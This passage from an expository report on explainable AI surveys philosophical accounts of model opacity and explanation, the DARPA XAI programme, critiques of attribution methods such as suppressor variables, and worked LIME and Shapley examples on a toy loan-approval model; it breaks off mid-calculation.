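# What problem explainable AI is meant to solve, and how philosophers have stated it

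## What is hidden in a trained model, and what does it mean to explain it?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that it is hard to know how they work or why they produce the outputs they do, even though they often do their job very well. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) lists some of the consequences: users hesitate to hand control to a machine they do not understand, engineers struggle to improve it, regulators cannot tell whether it treats personal data fairly, and scientists cannot judge how far an artificial network resembles a brain. Almost everybody agrees that something should be done about this, but there is much less agreement about what. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) remarks that lawyers, regulators,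 engineers and philosophers all endorse explainable AI, but that very few of them check what the others mean by it.

### How a network gets its parameters

Most of the debate concerns neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small functions, called "neurons", arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through another function that acts roughly as a threshold. The result goes to the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

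A learning algorithm sets the weights, using examples with known answers. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual procedure in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. A lender, for example, has the files of past borrowers and a record of who defaulted. The network starts with some initial weights and makes a prediction for each file, and a loss function measures how far off the prediction is. Suppose the right answer is 0 for a borrower who repaid and the network outputs 0.7. With squared loss, the error counts as 0.7², or 0.49. The algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average loss over all the examples. If the output for this borrower drops to 0.6, her loss drops to 0.36. The algorithm repeats this step many times. The developers then test the network on examples they had held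 back, and if it does badly, they change some settings and train it again.

The developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not choose the weights, and to that extent they do not decide how the network solves the problem. This is a large part of why machine learning is useful, since training can produce solutions that no programmer would have thought of, but it can also make those solutions hard to explain.

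### Why reading the parameters is not enough

A developer can open a trained model's file and read every weight, but there may be millions, too many for most readers to make sense of. The weights also interact. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 1, and responds only if the weighted sum exceeds 1.5. It responds when both inputs are 1, but not when only one is. So when the first input is 1, its weight makes no difference if the second input is 0, but decides whether the neuron responds if the second input is 1. A reader can see this at a glance with two inputs, but not with many layers of such neurons, and no weight has a contribution of its own that the reader could look up.

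Zednik also argues that many networks learn representations of abstract properties of their data, and that these do not correspond neatly to individual parameters. Someone who knew every weight could still miss the representations, which may be the most important thing to know. The philosopher Paul Humphreys illustrates the same problem in simulations with an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data, and we would still have to work out where in the data to find turbulence or temperature.

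Authors disagree about how much of the training process is obscure. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), nothing about it is mysterious, since students in a first course often write the algorithm themselves, and only the finished network is opaque. Stein and Raidl partly disagree, because designers with full access to training still cannot explain much of what happens in it. One example is "grokking", in which a network rather suddenly begins to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. They attribute this difficulty to features that training shares with complex systems in nature. For example, a small difference in the starting weights can grow into a large one later. The two positions are closer than they look, because a person can know the rule for each step without understanding the course that a million steps will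 take. Stein and Raidl call this failure to understand the course of training "learning opacity". They reserve "prediction opacity" for our ignorance of what the finished network has picked up from the data, which is the kind of opacity XAI mostly deals with.

### Humphreys's definition of opacity

Humphreys developed the notion of opacity for computer simulations, and writers on machine learning adopted it. In an early version, from a 2004 book quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), opacity meant only that most steps in a simulation cannot be directly inspected and verified. People now cite the definition in Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), which is that a process is opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if there are epistemically relevant elements of the process that X does not know at t.

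Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time, so a network that baffles a loan officer may be less opaque to its developer. It also depends on which elements are "epistemically relevant". Humphreys leaves this open because he thinks it varies with the process and sometimes with the person. For example, one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. Zednik counts an element as relevant if the person can cite it to explain some other element or the final output. He argues that individual weights are not relevant in this way for many people who deal with a network, so learning them would not make the system less opaque to those people.

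Humphreys also has a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X, given the kind of being X is, could not know all of the process's relevant elements. He thinks most computational science is essentially opaque to human beings because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow. The phrase about X's nature suggests a permanent barrier, which would put full transparency out of reach. Zednik reads it as a practical limit, set by the time, money and computing power people have, so that better tools can push it back. Humphreys's own paper gives this reading some support, because he allows that the opacity would disappear in cases where mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now handle only by simulation.

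Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, refine the definition by replacing "knowing" with having access to the steps of a justification and being able to survey them. A developer typically has access to everything in a network but can survey very little of it, while a person subject to its decisions can do neither. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes three sources of ignorance: some people lack technical training, which they could in principle acquire; some networks have too many connections for even a competent person to go through; and some systems, perhaps, are beyond any human's understanding. Humphreys's later work gives a reason to take that last possibility seriously. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he came to speak of the "representational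 opacity" of neural networks, whose internal representations need not match any concept for which we have a word.

### A refused loan

A simple example will make it easier to compare the competing ideas of explanation. A lender has trained a model on the records of past borrowers. The model takes in an applicant's income, her savings and whether she has defaulted on a loan before, and returns a decision. It refuses an applicant with a low income, no savings and no earlier default.

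The applicant will want to know why the lender refused her. She may also want to know whether it is treating her fairly and what she could change to be accepted next time. The developer will want to know whether the model is working as intended and, if this refusal was a mistake, which part of the network to alter. An auditor has to establish whether the model's decisions as a whole comply with discrimination law, so she cares about the refusal mainly as one instance of a pattern. A scientist might ask how the layers of the network turn three facts about a person into a refusal.

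The scientist might also ask whether the model's success reveals anything about why people fail to repay loans. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, warn that the literature often confuses explaining the network with using the network to explain the world. The word "model" adds to the confusion, because some authors use it for the network, which models borrowers, and others use it for a simplified model of the network. Here "the model" always means the trained system.

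A complete list of weights might be a true answer for all these people, but it would be no use to the applicant. "Build up some savings" might be excellent advice for her, though it wouldn't help the developer work out where to look. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the explanations themselves different or only the ways of presenting them.

### The vocabulary

The *explanandum* is the thing to be explained, and the *explanans* is the explanation offered for it. In the loan case, the explanandum might be this one refusal or the model's behaviour towards all applicants. A good explanans for the refusal may be a poor one for the model's overall behaviour.

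Many philosophers hold that explanation is *factive*, which means that both the explanandum (what is explained) and the explanans (what explains it) must be true. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that the model refused her because of an earlier default, but she has never defaulted. On the factive view, the letter does not explain the refusal at all. The letter would also fail, though less obviously, if it blamed her lack of savings when the model would have refused her with savings too. She does lack savings, but the letter's claim about the model is false.

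Some researchers try to avoid opacity by building models that people can understand from the start. Others apply a separate method to a finished model that wasn't designed to be understandable, which produces a *post hoc* explanation. One common kind is a *feature attribution*, a score for each input feature that is meant to measure how much the feature contributed to an output. Our applicant would get three scores, for income, savings and earlier default. Another is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate the complex one and then study in its place. It might be a short series of yes-or-no questions, and it might imitate the original for every possible applicant or only for people much like ours. Its *fidelity* is how closely it matches what the original does. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out a trade-off between a surrogate's simplicity, the range of cases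 it covers and its accuracy on those cases. The two kinds overlap, since some attribution scores are the weights of a simple linear surrogate.

### Theories of explanation

Philosophers debated what an explanation is long before anyone needed to explain a neural network. The modern debate starts with Carl Hempel, whose theory is set out in detail in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. For Hempel, to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, which must include at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, we can explain why a gas expanded by deducing it from the facts that the gas was heated at constant pressure and that all gases expand when heated that way. Hempel thought such a deduction gives us understanding by showing that the event was to be expected.

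James Woodward replaces the laws in Hempel's account of explanation with causes. The same encyclopedia's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) covers his view that C causes E if some possible intervention on C, affecting E only through C, would change E. To explain E, we must therefore say what would have happened if the cause had been different. Birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

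A third group of philosophers, the "new mechanists", look inside the system. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives their common definition of a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. They would explain a nerve impulse by describing the cell membrane, its channels and the order in which the channels open and close. A clinical trial that shows only that a drug works does not identify a mechanism.

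Bas van Fraassen's theory is pragmatic, meaning that explanation depends on context. He takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question, and "Why is this conductor warped?" is not yet a complete question. It may mean "Why this conductor rather than that one?" or "Why now rather than yesterday?", and the questioner may want to know the cause of the shape or its purpose. Hempel would have agreed that a helpful answer depends on the audience, but he thought there was also a single relation of explaining, independent of the audience, for a theory to describe, and van Fraassen denies that there is.

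### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Researchers use the field's two most common terms, "interpretability" and "explanation," in different ways. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model interpretable if its design makes it understandable. She uses "explaining" for attempts to make sense of a black box afterwards, which she thinks people should stop doing in high-stakes cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues use "interpretability" for the degree to which a person can comprehend a model or a decision, and they count post hoc methods among the ways of achieving it. They would therefore say that a surrogate model contributes to interpretability, while Rudin would see using one as giving up on making the model itself interpretable.

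Practitioners disagree too. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with fifteen people from industry and academia, seven of whom called the terms interchangeable while the rest drew a distinction. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) still finds the usage inconsistent. Since no distinction is generally accepted, this report uses both words to mean how far people can understand a system, except when discussing an author's own distinction.

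## How have machine-learning researchers stated the problem?

### Early explanation systems and the DARPA programme

People wanted computer systems to explain themselves before the term "explainable AI" existed. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, had a significant explanation component, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025). In the 1980s Ryszard Michalski proposed that people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in natural language.

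Early programs like MYCIN were easier to explain in one respect, because they drew inferences from explicit rules and a programmer could have the system print the steps it had taken. A lender's program of this kind might print that an applicant had a low income and no savings, and that under its rules such applicants are refused. But according to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), these traces did not help users understand as much as they needed to, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. So people were already dissatisfied with explanations of systems that had no hidden parameters.

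The term "XAI" is usually credited to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues recount in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that DARPA drew up the programme in 2015, started it in 2017 and closed it in 2021. Gunning (2016) presented the plan to prospective applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It had three parts: models that are easier to explain, an interface for delivering explanations, and the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams worked on models and interfaces, and another worked on the psychology.

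DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. It had in mind users who depend on a system they didn't build, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to pursue a lead that an algorithm has flagged. Gunning and Aha list six things such a user might ask: why the system acted as it did, why it didn't act otherwise, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to rely on it, and how to correct a mistake.

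"Why did you do that?" is a request for reasons, but a table of error rates, which contains no reasons, might be a good answer to "When do you fail?" DARPA could put both questions on one list because it judged explanations by their effect on the user. Its evaluators planned experiments in which people would do a task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. They would then measure the users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

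### Lipton on the several aims of interpretability

While DARPA was preparing its programme, machine-learning researchers were already publishing many papers that called one model or another "interpretable". Few of these papers defined the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asked what their authors wanted from interpretability and found five aims:

- **Trust.** People want to be comfortable relying on a model. If that only means confidence that the model is accurate, then accuracy tests are enough and interpretability adds nothing. It may also mean confidence that the model errs only where a human would err too.
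- **Causality.** Scientists hope that a model's associations will suggest causes they can test.
- **Transferability.** A model should keep working when circumstances change. Lipton cites a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. This was true in the data, because hospitals treated asthmatics more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care.
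- **Informativeness.** A person who makes the final decision may want more from the model than its verdict, for instance a few similar past cases.
- **Fair and ethical decisions.** People want to check a decision against moral standards, and perhaps to contest it.

Researchers score a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers. Lipton argues that people who also ask for an interpretation presumably all want something that the score leaves out. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but ethics and legality are hard to express as a number for the algorithm to maximise.

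Researchers also had different ideas of what makes a model interpretable. Some wanted transparency, which could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that we understand the training algorithm well enough to prove things about it. Others were content with post hoc explanations. These ideas sometimes conflict. People aren't transparent in any of these ways, but we think they can explain their decisions, which they do post hoc. Nobody can step through a linear model with thousands of inputs, even though linear models, which just add up weighted inputs, are supposed to be the transparent alternative to neural networks. A linear model's weights can also mislead. In one of Lipton's examples, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes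 indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Lipton concludes that "interpretability" covers several concepts, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which they mean. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open which kind researchers should pursue.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim on incompleteness

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define "interpretability" as how well a system can be explained in terms a person can follow. They think a system can do without it if mistakes don't matter much, or if engineers have studied the problem well enough to trust the system, and they give the example of a machine that sorts letters by postal code. On their account, people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is *incomplete*, so that no one can fully test or optimise for what they want.

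Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in a system's estimate of a missile's position and reason about it. A lender who wants a "fair" model may not be able to turn her notion of fairness into a formula, and even if she protects the groups she has thought of, the model may be biased in a way she hasn't considered. Safety is similar, since no one can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. Other cases include scientific understanding, where we lack a complete statement of what knowledge is, and systems that optimise a proxy for the real goal, such as a clinical system optimised to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Sometimes two goals are clear but the trade-off between them is not. An explanation helps in these cases by letting a person notice what the formal problem left out.

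Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose three ways to test explanations. In the loan case, a researcher could give real auditors the explanations and see whether they catch more discrimination. She could instead ask volunteers to predict the model's decision from an explanation, which is cheaper but further from the real task. Or she could involve no people and score explanations by a proxy, such as the number of rules in a surrogate model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once studies with people have shown that they track the quality of explanations.

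Lipton, like Doshi-Velez and Kim, traces the demand for explanations to a gap between the objective a developer can write down and the one people care about. This gap can arise in many places, which helps explain why researchers trying to close it have worked on different problems.

### The complaint in 2026

Neither paper settled the matter. *Towards a Rigorous Science* is now a standard citation for the lack of a definition, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes both papers as responses to a lack of consensus, then discusses bad scientific practice in the field. In July 2026, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argued in the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that researchers work in the wrong order, inventing methods first and saying only later, if ever, what the methods are for.

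Their evidence comes from two surveys. For the literature survey, they collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. They asked Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper. The questions were about what the paper claims, because the team did not trust the model to judge whether the claims were right. About 77% of the papers claimed a new method as their main contribution, and 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model. Only 11% claimed to formally define interpretability or explainability, and 11% claimed to include a study with human users.

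It is fair to conclude from the 11% figure that definitions are uncommon, but not that nine papers in ten have no clear problem. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Errors at that rate could account for much of the 11%, or the model could have missed as many definitions as it found. The team also asked only for a *mathematical* definition of explainability as such. A paper that said in plain words what it was trying to explain would not count, even though Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a good problem statement need not be purely mathematical. In addition, half of the papers claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by design, while the position paper criticizes post hoc methods. The pattern does seem stable, since the share with definitions was low at all three conferences and lower still in two other fields the team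 checked.

For the other survey they questioned 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and analysed the answers of the 34 who had used post hoc methods. About 71% of the 34 worked at universities. Respondents could give several goals; 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% to enhance trust and 53% to debug or improve a model. Feature attribution was the most popular kind of method, but respondents mentioned 16 different attribution methods. More had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%).

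When asked about difficulties, 15 of the 34 participants said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, so at least seven said both. They may have been right that the explanations helped, since a person can find a bug using a dubious explanation and then confirm it another way. But Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that users can also be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to take part.

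One might reply that machine learning usually progresses this way. Researchers built deep networks that worked long before they had a theory of them, and the same could happen with explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that everyone could see deep networks improving because their predictions got better on shared tests, while explanations have no comparable sign of progress. This seems right to me, but it supports agreeing on tests and leaves open whether anybody needs a general definition.

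### A feature that predicts nothing and gets a large weight

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that popular attribution methods mislead people because no one said what question an attribution score should be used to answer. A small example, adapted from one of theirs, shows how.

Suppose we want to predict a signal *z*, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. There is also a distractor *d*, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance and independent of *z*. We can observe neither the signal on its own nor a clean version of it. We have two inputs, *x*₁ = *z* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*. There are four equally likely cases:

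| *z* | *d* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always right, because the subtraction cancels the distractor. Its weights are 1 and −1, so judged by size the two inputs matter equally. But *x*₂ alone is useless for predicting *z*. When *x*₂ is +1, *z* is +1 in one case and −1 in the other, so a guess based on *x*₂ is right half the time, the same as chance. *x*₁ alone determines *z* when it is 2 or −2, which happens half the time. Otherwise we have to guess, so we are right in ½ + ½ × ½ = 75% of cases.

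Statisticians call an input like *x*₂ a *suppressor variable*. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to adjust the reading. Age then gets a weight even though it has no association with the disease.

From the weight of −1, we can work out what happens to the output if we change *x*₂ and hold *x*₁ fixed. If *x*₁ is 0 and we switch *x*₂ from +1 to −1, the output goes from −1 to +1. This matters to anyone who wants to know how the function behaves. But we can't work out from the weight whether *x*₂ is associated with *z*, and in fact *x*₂ is not. Nor can we work out what would happen if we changed the distractor in the world. Both inputs would then move together, and the output would stay the same.

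The problem also arises with nonlinear models and with methods other than reading off weights. Haufe and colleagues cite proofs that a range of attribution methods, including LIME and common versions of Shapley values, can give importance to suppressors. The usual test of faithfulness, in which researchers remove a supposedly important feature and see whether the model gets worse, does not expose the problem. Removing *x*₂ lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so the score passes. Choosing a simpler model, as Rudin recommends, would not help here, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ is already about as simple as a model can be.

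Suppose *x*₂ records an applicant's sex and *x*₁ is a test score that mixes ability with an irrelevant effect of sex. The model uses *x*₂ to remove that effect from the score, and its decisions are statistically independent of sex. An auditor who sees the large weight on sex might suspect discrimination. Even if she knew how the model used sex, she might object that two applicants with the same test score and different sexes can get different decisions. But she can't tell from the weight alone which of these situations she should worry about.

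### Is the attribution wrong?

A defender of attribution methods can say that the score describes only the model, and describes it correctly. Martens and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a credit decision, where "Why did the system deny me credit?" is a different question from "Why am I not creditworthy?" On this view, the weight given to *x*₂ is correct, and anyone who concludes that *x*₂ predicts *z* has made the mistake Knoks and Raleigh warn about, confusing the network with the world.

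I think this reply answers the charge that the attribution is false. Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that standard, *x*₂ should score zero. But a developer who deleted *x*₂ because it scored zero would lose a quarter of the model's accuracy. The original weight was more useful for her purpose. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model actually uses.

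The reply is less helpful to the people who use these methods. They often want to find new risk factors for a disease, or to learn what would help a patient, and for that they need facts about the world. Even the claim that the model "uses" *x*₂ is less clear than it sounds, because the output doesn't vary with *x*₂ across the data. So the reply works only if whoever supplies a score also says which question it answers. Haufe and colleagues complain that researchers rarely do this.

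### Three proposed repairs

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what a particular group of people needs to know, turn that need into a mathematical problem, and only then design a method to solve it. Researchers could then test the method on artificial data where the right answer is known, as in the example above. One existing formal problem is to find the smallest intervention on an applicant's circumstances that would change a decision. Because this problem was stated precisely, researchers could prove that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another, which lenders rarely have.

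An objection to requiring formal problems comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim. If people want explanations just where they cannot formalise their goals, then we seem to be requiring what they lack. A lender who could define fairness completely could test for it directly, and would have less need of an explanation. The objection is not decisive, because one can specify what information an explanation should contain without specifying the goal it serves. The question "Which inputs would change this decision if altered alone?" is precise even if our idea of fairness is vague. But someone must still judge whether that is the right information. "Does the output depend on *x*₂?" and "Is *x*₂ associated with the target?" are equally precise, but they have opposite answers. Haufe and colleagues concede that no formal proof can show that a formalisation is the correct one, and they suggest that experts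 from several disciplines seek consensus on it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that a paper should specify what it is explaining and to whom, even if only in words, and make claims that an experiment could refute. They offer the counterfactual explanation as an example to follow. It tells a rejected loan applicant the smallest change to her file that would have got her the loan. They also want explanations to support what people do with them.

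This would clear up a good deal of confusion, but an explanation can meet the requirement and still serve its audience badly. Lipton warned that researchers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may end up producing plausible but misleading ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues guard against this by also asking that explanations be faithful to the model. But faithfulness is not enough. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender who truthfully tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request, but doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. The explanandum and audience are clear and the explanation is faithful, but the lender picked it to suit itself. So it also matters who chooses among the true explanations, and for whose purpose.

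The position paper *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, March 2026) treats explainable AI as causal inference. Karimi thinks that researchers disagree because they have ignored an existing standard of correctness, the true causal model of the system in question. A *structural causal model* lists the variables in a system, gives an equation for how each depends on its causes, and assigns probabilities to the outside influences. With this model, we can work out what we would observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The idea is clearly similar to Woodward's account of explanation.

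Karimi sorts the field's questions into six, two each about the data, the workings of the model and its individual decisions. His first theorem is that anyone with the true causal model can answer all six questions. His second is that anyone whose causal model is wrong in any equation or in its probabilities will get at least one wrong. Under this approach, someone who asks whether the distractor *x*₂ "matters" has to say which causal model they mean, because the output depends on *x*₂ in the model of the predictor, but *x*₂ has no influence on *z* in the model of the world.

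The theorems prove less than the paper's title suggests. Karimi defines a correct and complete answer as whatever the true causal model predicts, so having the true model is sufficient by definition. To show that it is also necessary, he assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, so a wrong model must answer at least one incorrectly. Someone who doubted that explanations are always causal would reject the definition.

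Karimi denies that this makes the result empty. He compares it to the best possible classifier in statistics, an ideal that no one can reach but that defines what we are approximating. He admits that he is replacing one hard problem with another, since even unlimited observations often fit several causal models equally well. He also grants that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot a pattern or a bias.

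A further difficulty arises even when we have a complete causal model, as we do for the trained network itself. Its weights and connections determine what every intervention on it would do, so by Karimi's definition they provide correct and complete answers about how it works. But a developer who has them may still understand very little. Karimi recognises this and calls for simpler causal models built from concepts people can follow. He accepts that no single choice of concepts is correct for everyone, and the true causal model does not determine which simplification a developer, an auditor or a refused applicant should get.

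## Is the thing to be explained the model or its outputs?

Mittelstadt and colleagues find that people in explainable AI want to know either how a trained model functions in general or how it behaved in a particular case. For example, an auditor asks how a lender's model treats applicants in general, while a refused applicant asks about one output. Researchers often call an explanation of the whole model "global" and an explanation of one output "local".

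To compare the two, we need a model simple enough to write down. Suppose each of the lender's three inputs has only two values: high or low income, savings or no savings, and an earlier default or none. After training, the model approves an applicant if and only if she has no earlier default and has a high income, savings, or both. It approves three of the eight possible applicants. We can explain this model without special methods, so we can use it to check what those methods produce.

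### Four things to explain

Our applicant has a low income, no savings and no earlier default. The model refused her because she had neither a high income nor savings. This explains one output without mentioning default. An explanation of the model's overall behaviour would have to mention it, because the model refuses anyone with an earlier default, whatever their income or savings.

Neither account explains why training produced this model. Perhaps most borrowers in the records who had defaulted once defaulted again, or perhaps there were only a few such borrowers and they happened to be bad risks. The developer could not tell which from the rule alone. She would have to examine the data and the course of training.

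Fourth, one might want to explain the part of the world that the model is about, here why people fail to repay loans. An earlier default may cause a later one, for instance because other lenders then charge the borrower more, or unsteady work may cause both. Either way, the earlier default would help to predict the later one, so training could produce the same rule.

### What an opaque model can teach us about the world

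The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is a lack of evidence connecting the two, which she calls "link uncertainty". She mostly rejects the natural thought that a model nobody understands cannot help us understand anything else.

Her simplest case involves no machine learning. Thomas Schelling wanted to know how neighbourhoods become segregated. He put two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. He repeated this until no coin had to move, and the board ended up segregated. Anyone can understand this model completely. But at first it established only that mild individual preferences *could* produce segregation without institutional racism. To explain why actual cities are segregated, researchers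 needed evidence that people there move for such reasons, and for many years they lacked even limited evidence.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the look of a mole to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why it makes sense to biopsy a particular mole. "Deep patient" predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers found that it did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test doesn't distinguish patients who will develop the disease from those who won't. If so, the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, and it can at most suggest hypotheses about the causes of disease. The third network predicts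 sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it identified the gay man correctly 91% of the time. Its developers took this to support a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones.

The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't. To confirm that the patterns a network has found also hold in the world, researchers must have some idea what those patterns are. Sullivan accepts this, but thinks a rough idea is enough. For example, a map of the image regions that most affected the output can show that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. So we need some understanding of the model, though much less than a full account of its workings.

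One could also ask how much of the understanding in the melanoma case comes from the network, since doctors already knew so much. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates the role of these models in explanation. Jensen holds that they are grounded in data from the start, unlike Schelling's board, and that the missing knowledge is of the causal mechanisms behind the patterns they find. Sullivan takes the comparison with simple models further in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, arguing that machine-learning models in science work as highly idealised toy models. On either view, the missing evidence is about the world, and a lender with a perfect explanation of its own model would still have to look elsewhere to learn why people default.

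### How LIME explains an output

The two best-known methods for explaining single outputs both produce feature attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple surrogate to the model's behaviour near one input. For a program that classifies texts, it works as follows:

1. Describe the text by which words it contains, even if the classifier itself uses something less readable.
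2. Make many variants of the text by deleting words at random.
3. Run the classifier on every variant and record the outputs.
4. Give each variant a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, allowing it only a small number of words. The weights it gives those words are the explanation.

At no point does LIME use anything inside the classifier, so it works on any model whatever.

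Ribeiro and colleagues tried their explanation method on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of new posts right. For one post, the words that the explanation weighted heavily included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. In the training data, they found "Posting" in 22% of the examples, 99% of which were about atheism. The weights helped to explain one output, and the counts helped to explain why training had produced such a classifier.

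We can apply a crude version of LIME to our applicant by ignoring every variant that differs from her in more than one respect. Real LIME instead reduces the weights gradually with distance. The model approves her if we give her either a high income or savings, but still refuses her if we give her a default. A surrogate that awards one point for a high income, one for savings and none for a default, and approves anyone with at least one point, is right about her and all three variants. But the surrogate also approves people with a high income and an earlier default, whom the model refuses. It is wrong about three of the eight possible applicants.

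Ribeiro and colleagues say that fidelity near one input does not imply fidelity everywhere. They also distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and to help people decide whether to trust a model, they propose showing them a varied selection of outputs with an explanation of each. In our crude version of the lender's model, this could work only if the selection included somebody better off, because default gets no weight for any applicant who has a low income and no savings.

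### How Shapley values explain an output

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its members according to what each contributes. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based an explanation method called SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the features are the members and the model's output is what they jointly produce.

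In the simplest version, we start with a reference applicant and turn her into the applicant we are interested in, one feature at a time. We note how much the output changes at each step. The change from a given feature can depend on which features we have already switched, so we go through every possible order and take the average. If *v*(*S*) is the output when we have switched the features in the set *S*, and there are *n* features in all, the score for feature *i* is

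φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that don't contain *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only this one has three desirable properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the starting point. A missing feature must score zero. And if we change the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall. But the proof applies only once we have decided what it means for a feature to be missing. In our version a missing feature takes the reference applicant's value, and the proof doesn't determine who that applicant should be.

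### The refused applicant's scores

Let the output be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and start with an approved applicant who has a high income, savings and no default. If we lower her income first, the model still approves her because she has savings. It refuses her only when we also take away her savings, so savings gets the whole change of −1. If we take away her savings first, income gets the −1 instead. The two orders are equally common, so averaging over them gives income and savings −1/2 each. Default scores 0 because she has no default before or after the changes.

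The zero is correct, even though the model refuses every applicant who has a default. Neither our applicant nor the approved one has a default, so this feature cannot explain why the model refused one and approved the other. The same is true of a comparison with any other approved applicant, because none of them has a default.

Now suppose we start from the average of all eight possible applicants. When a feature is missing, we average the output over both its values. The averages are:

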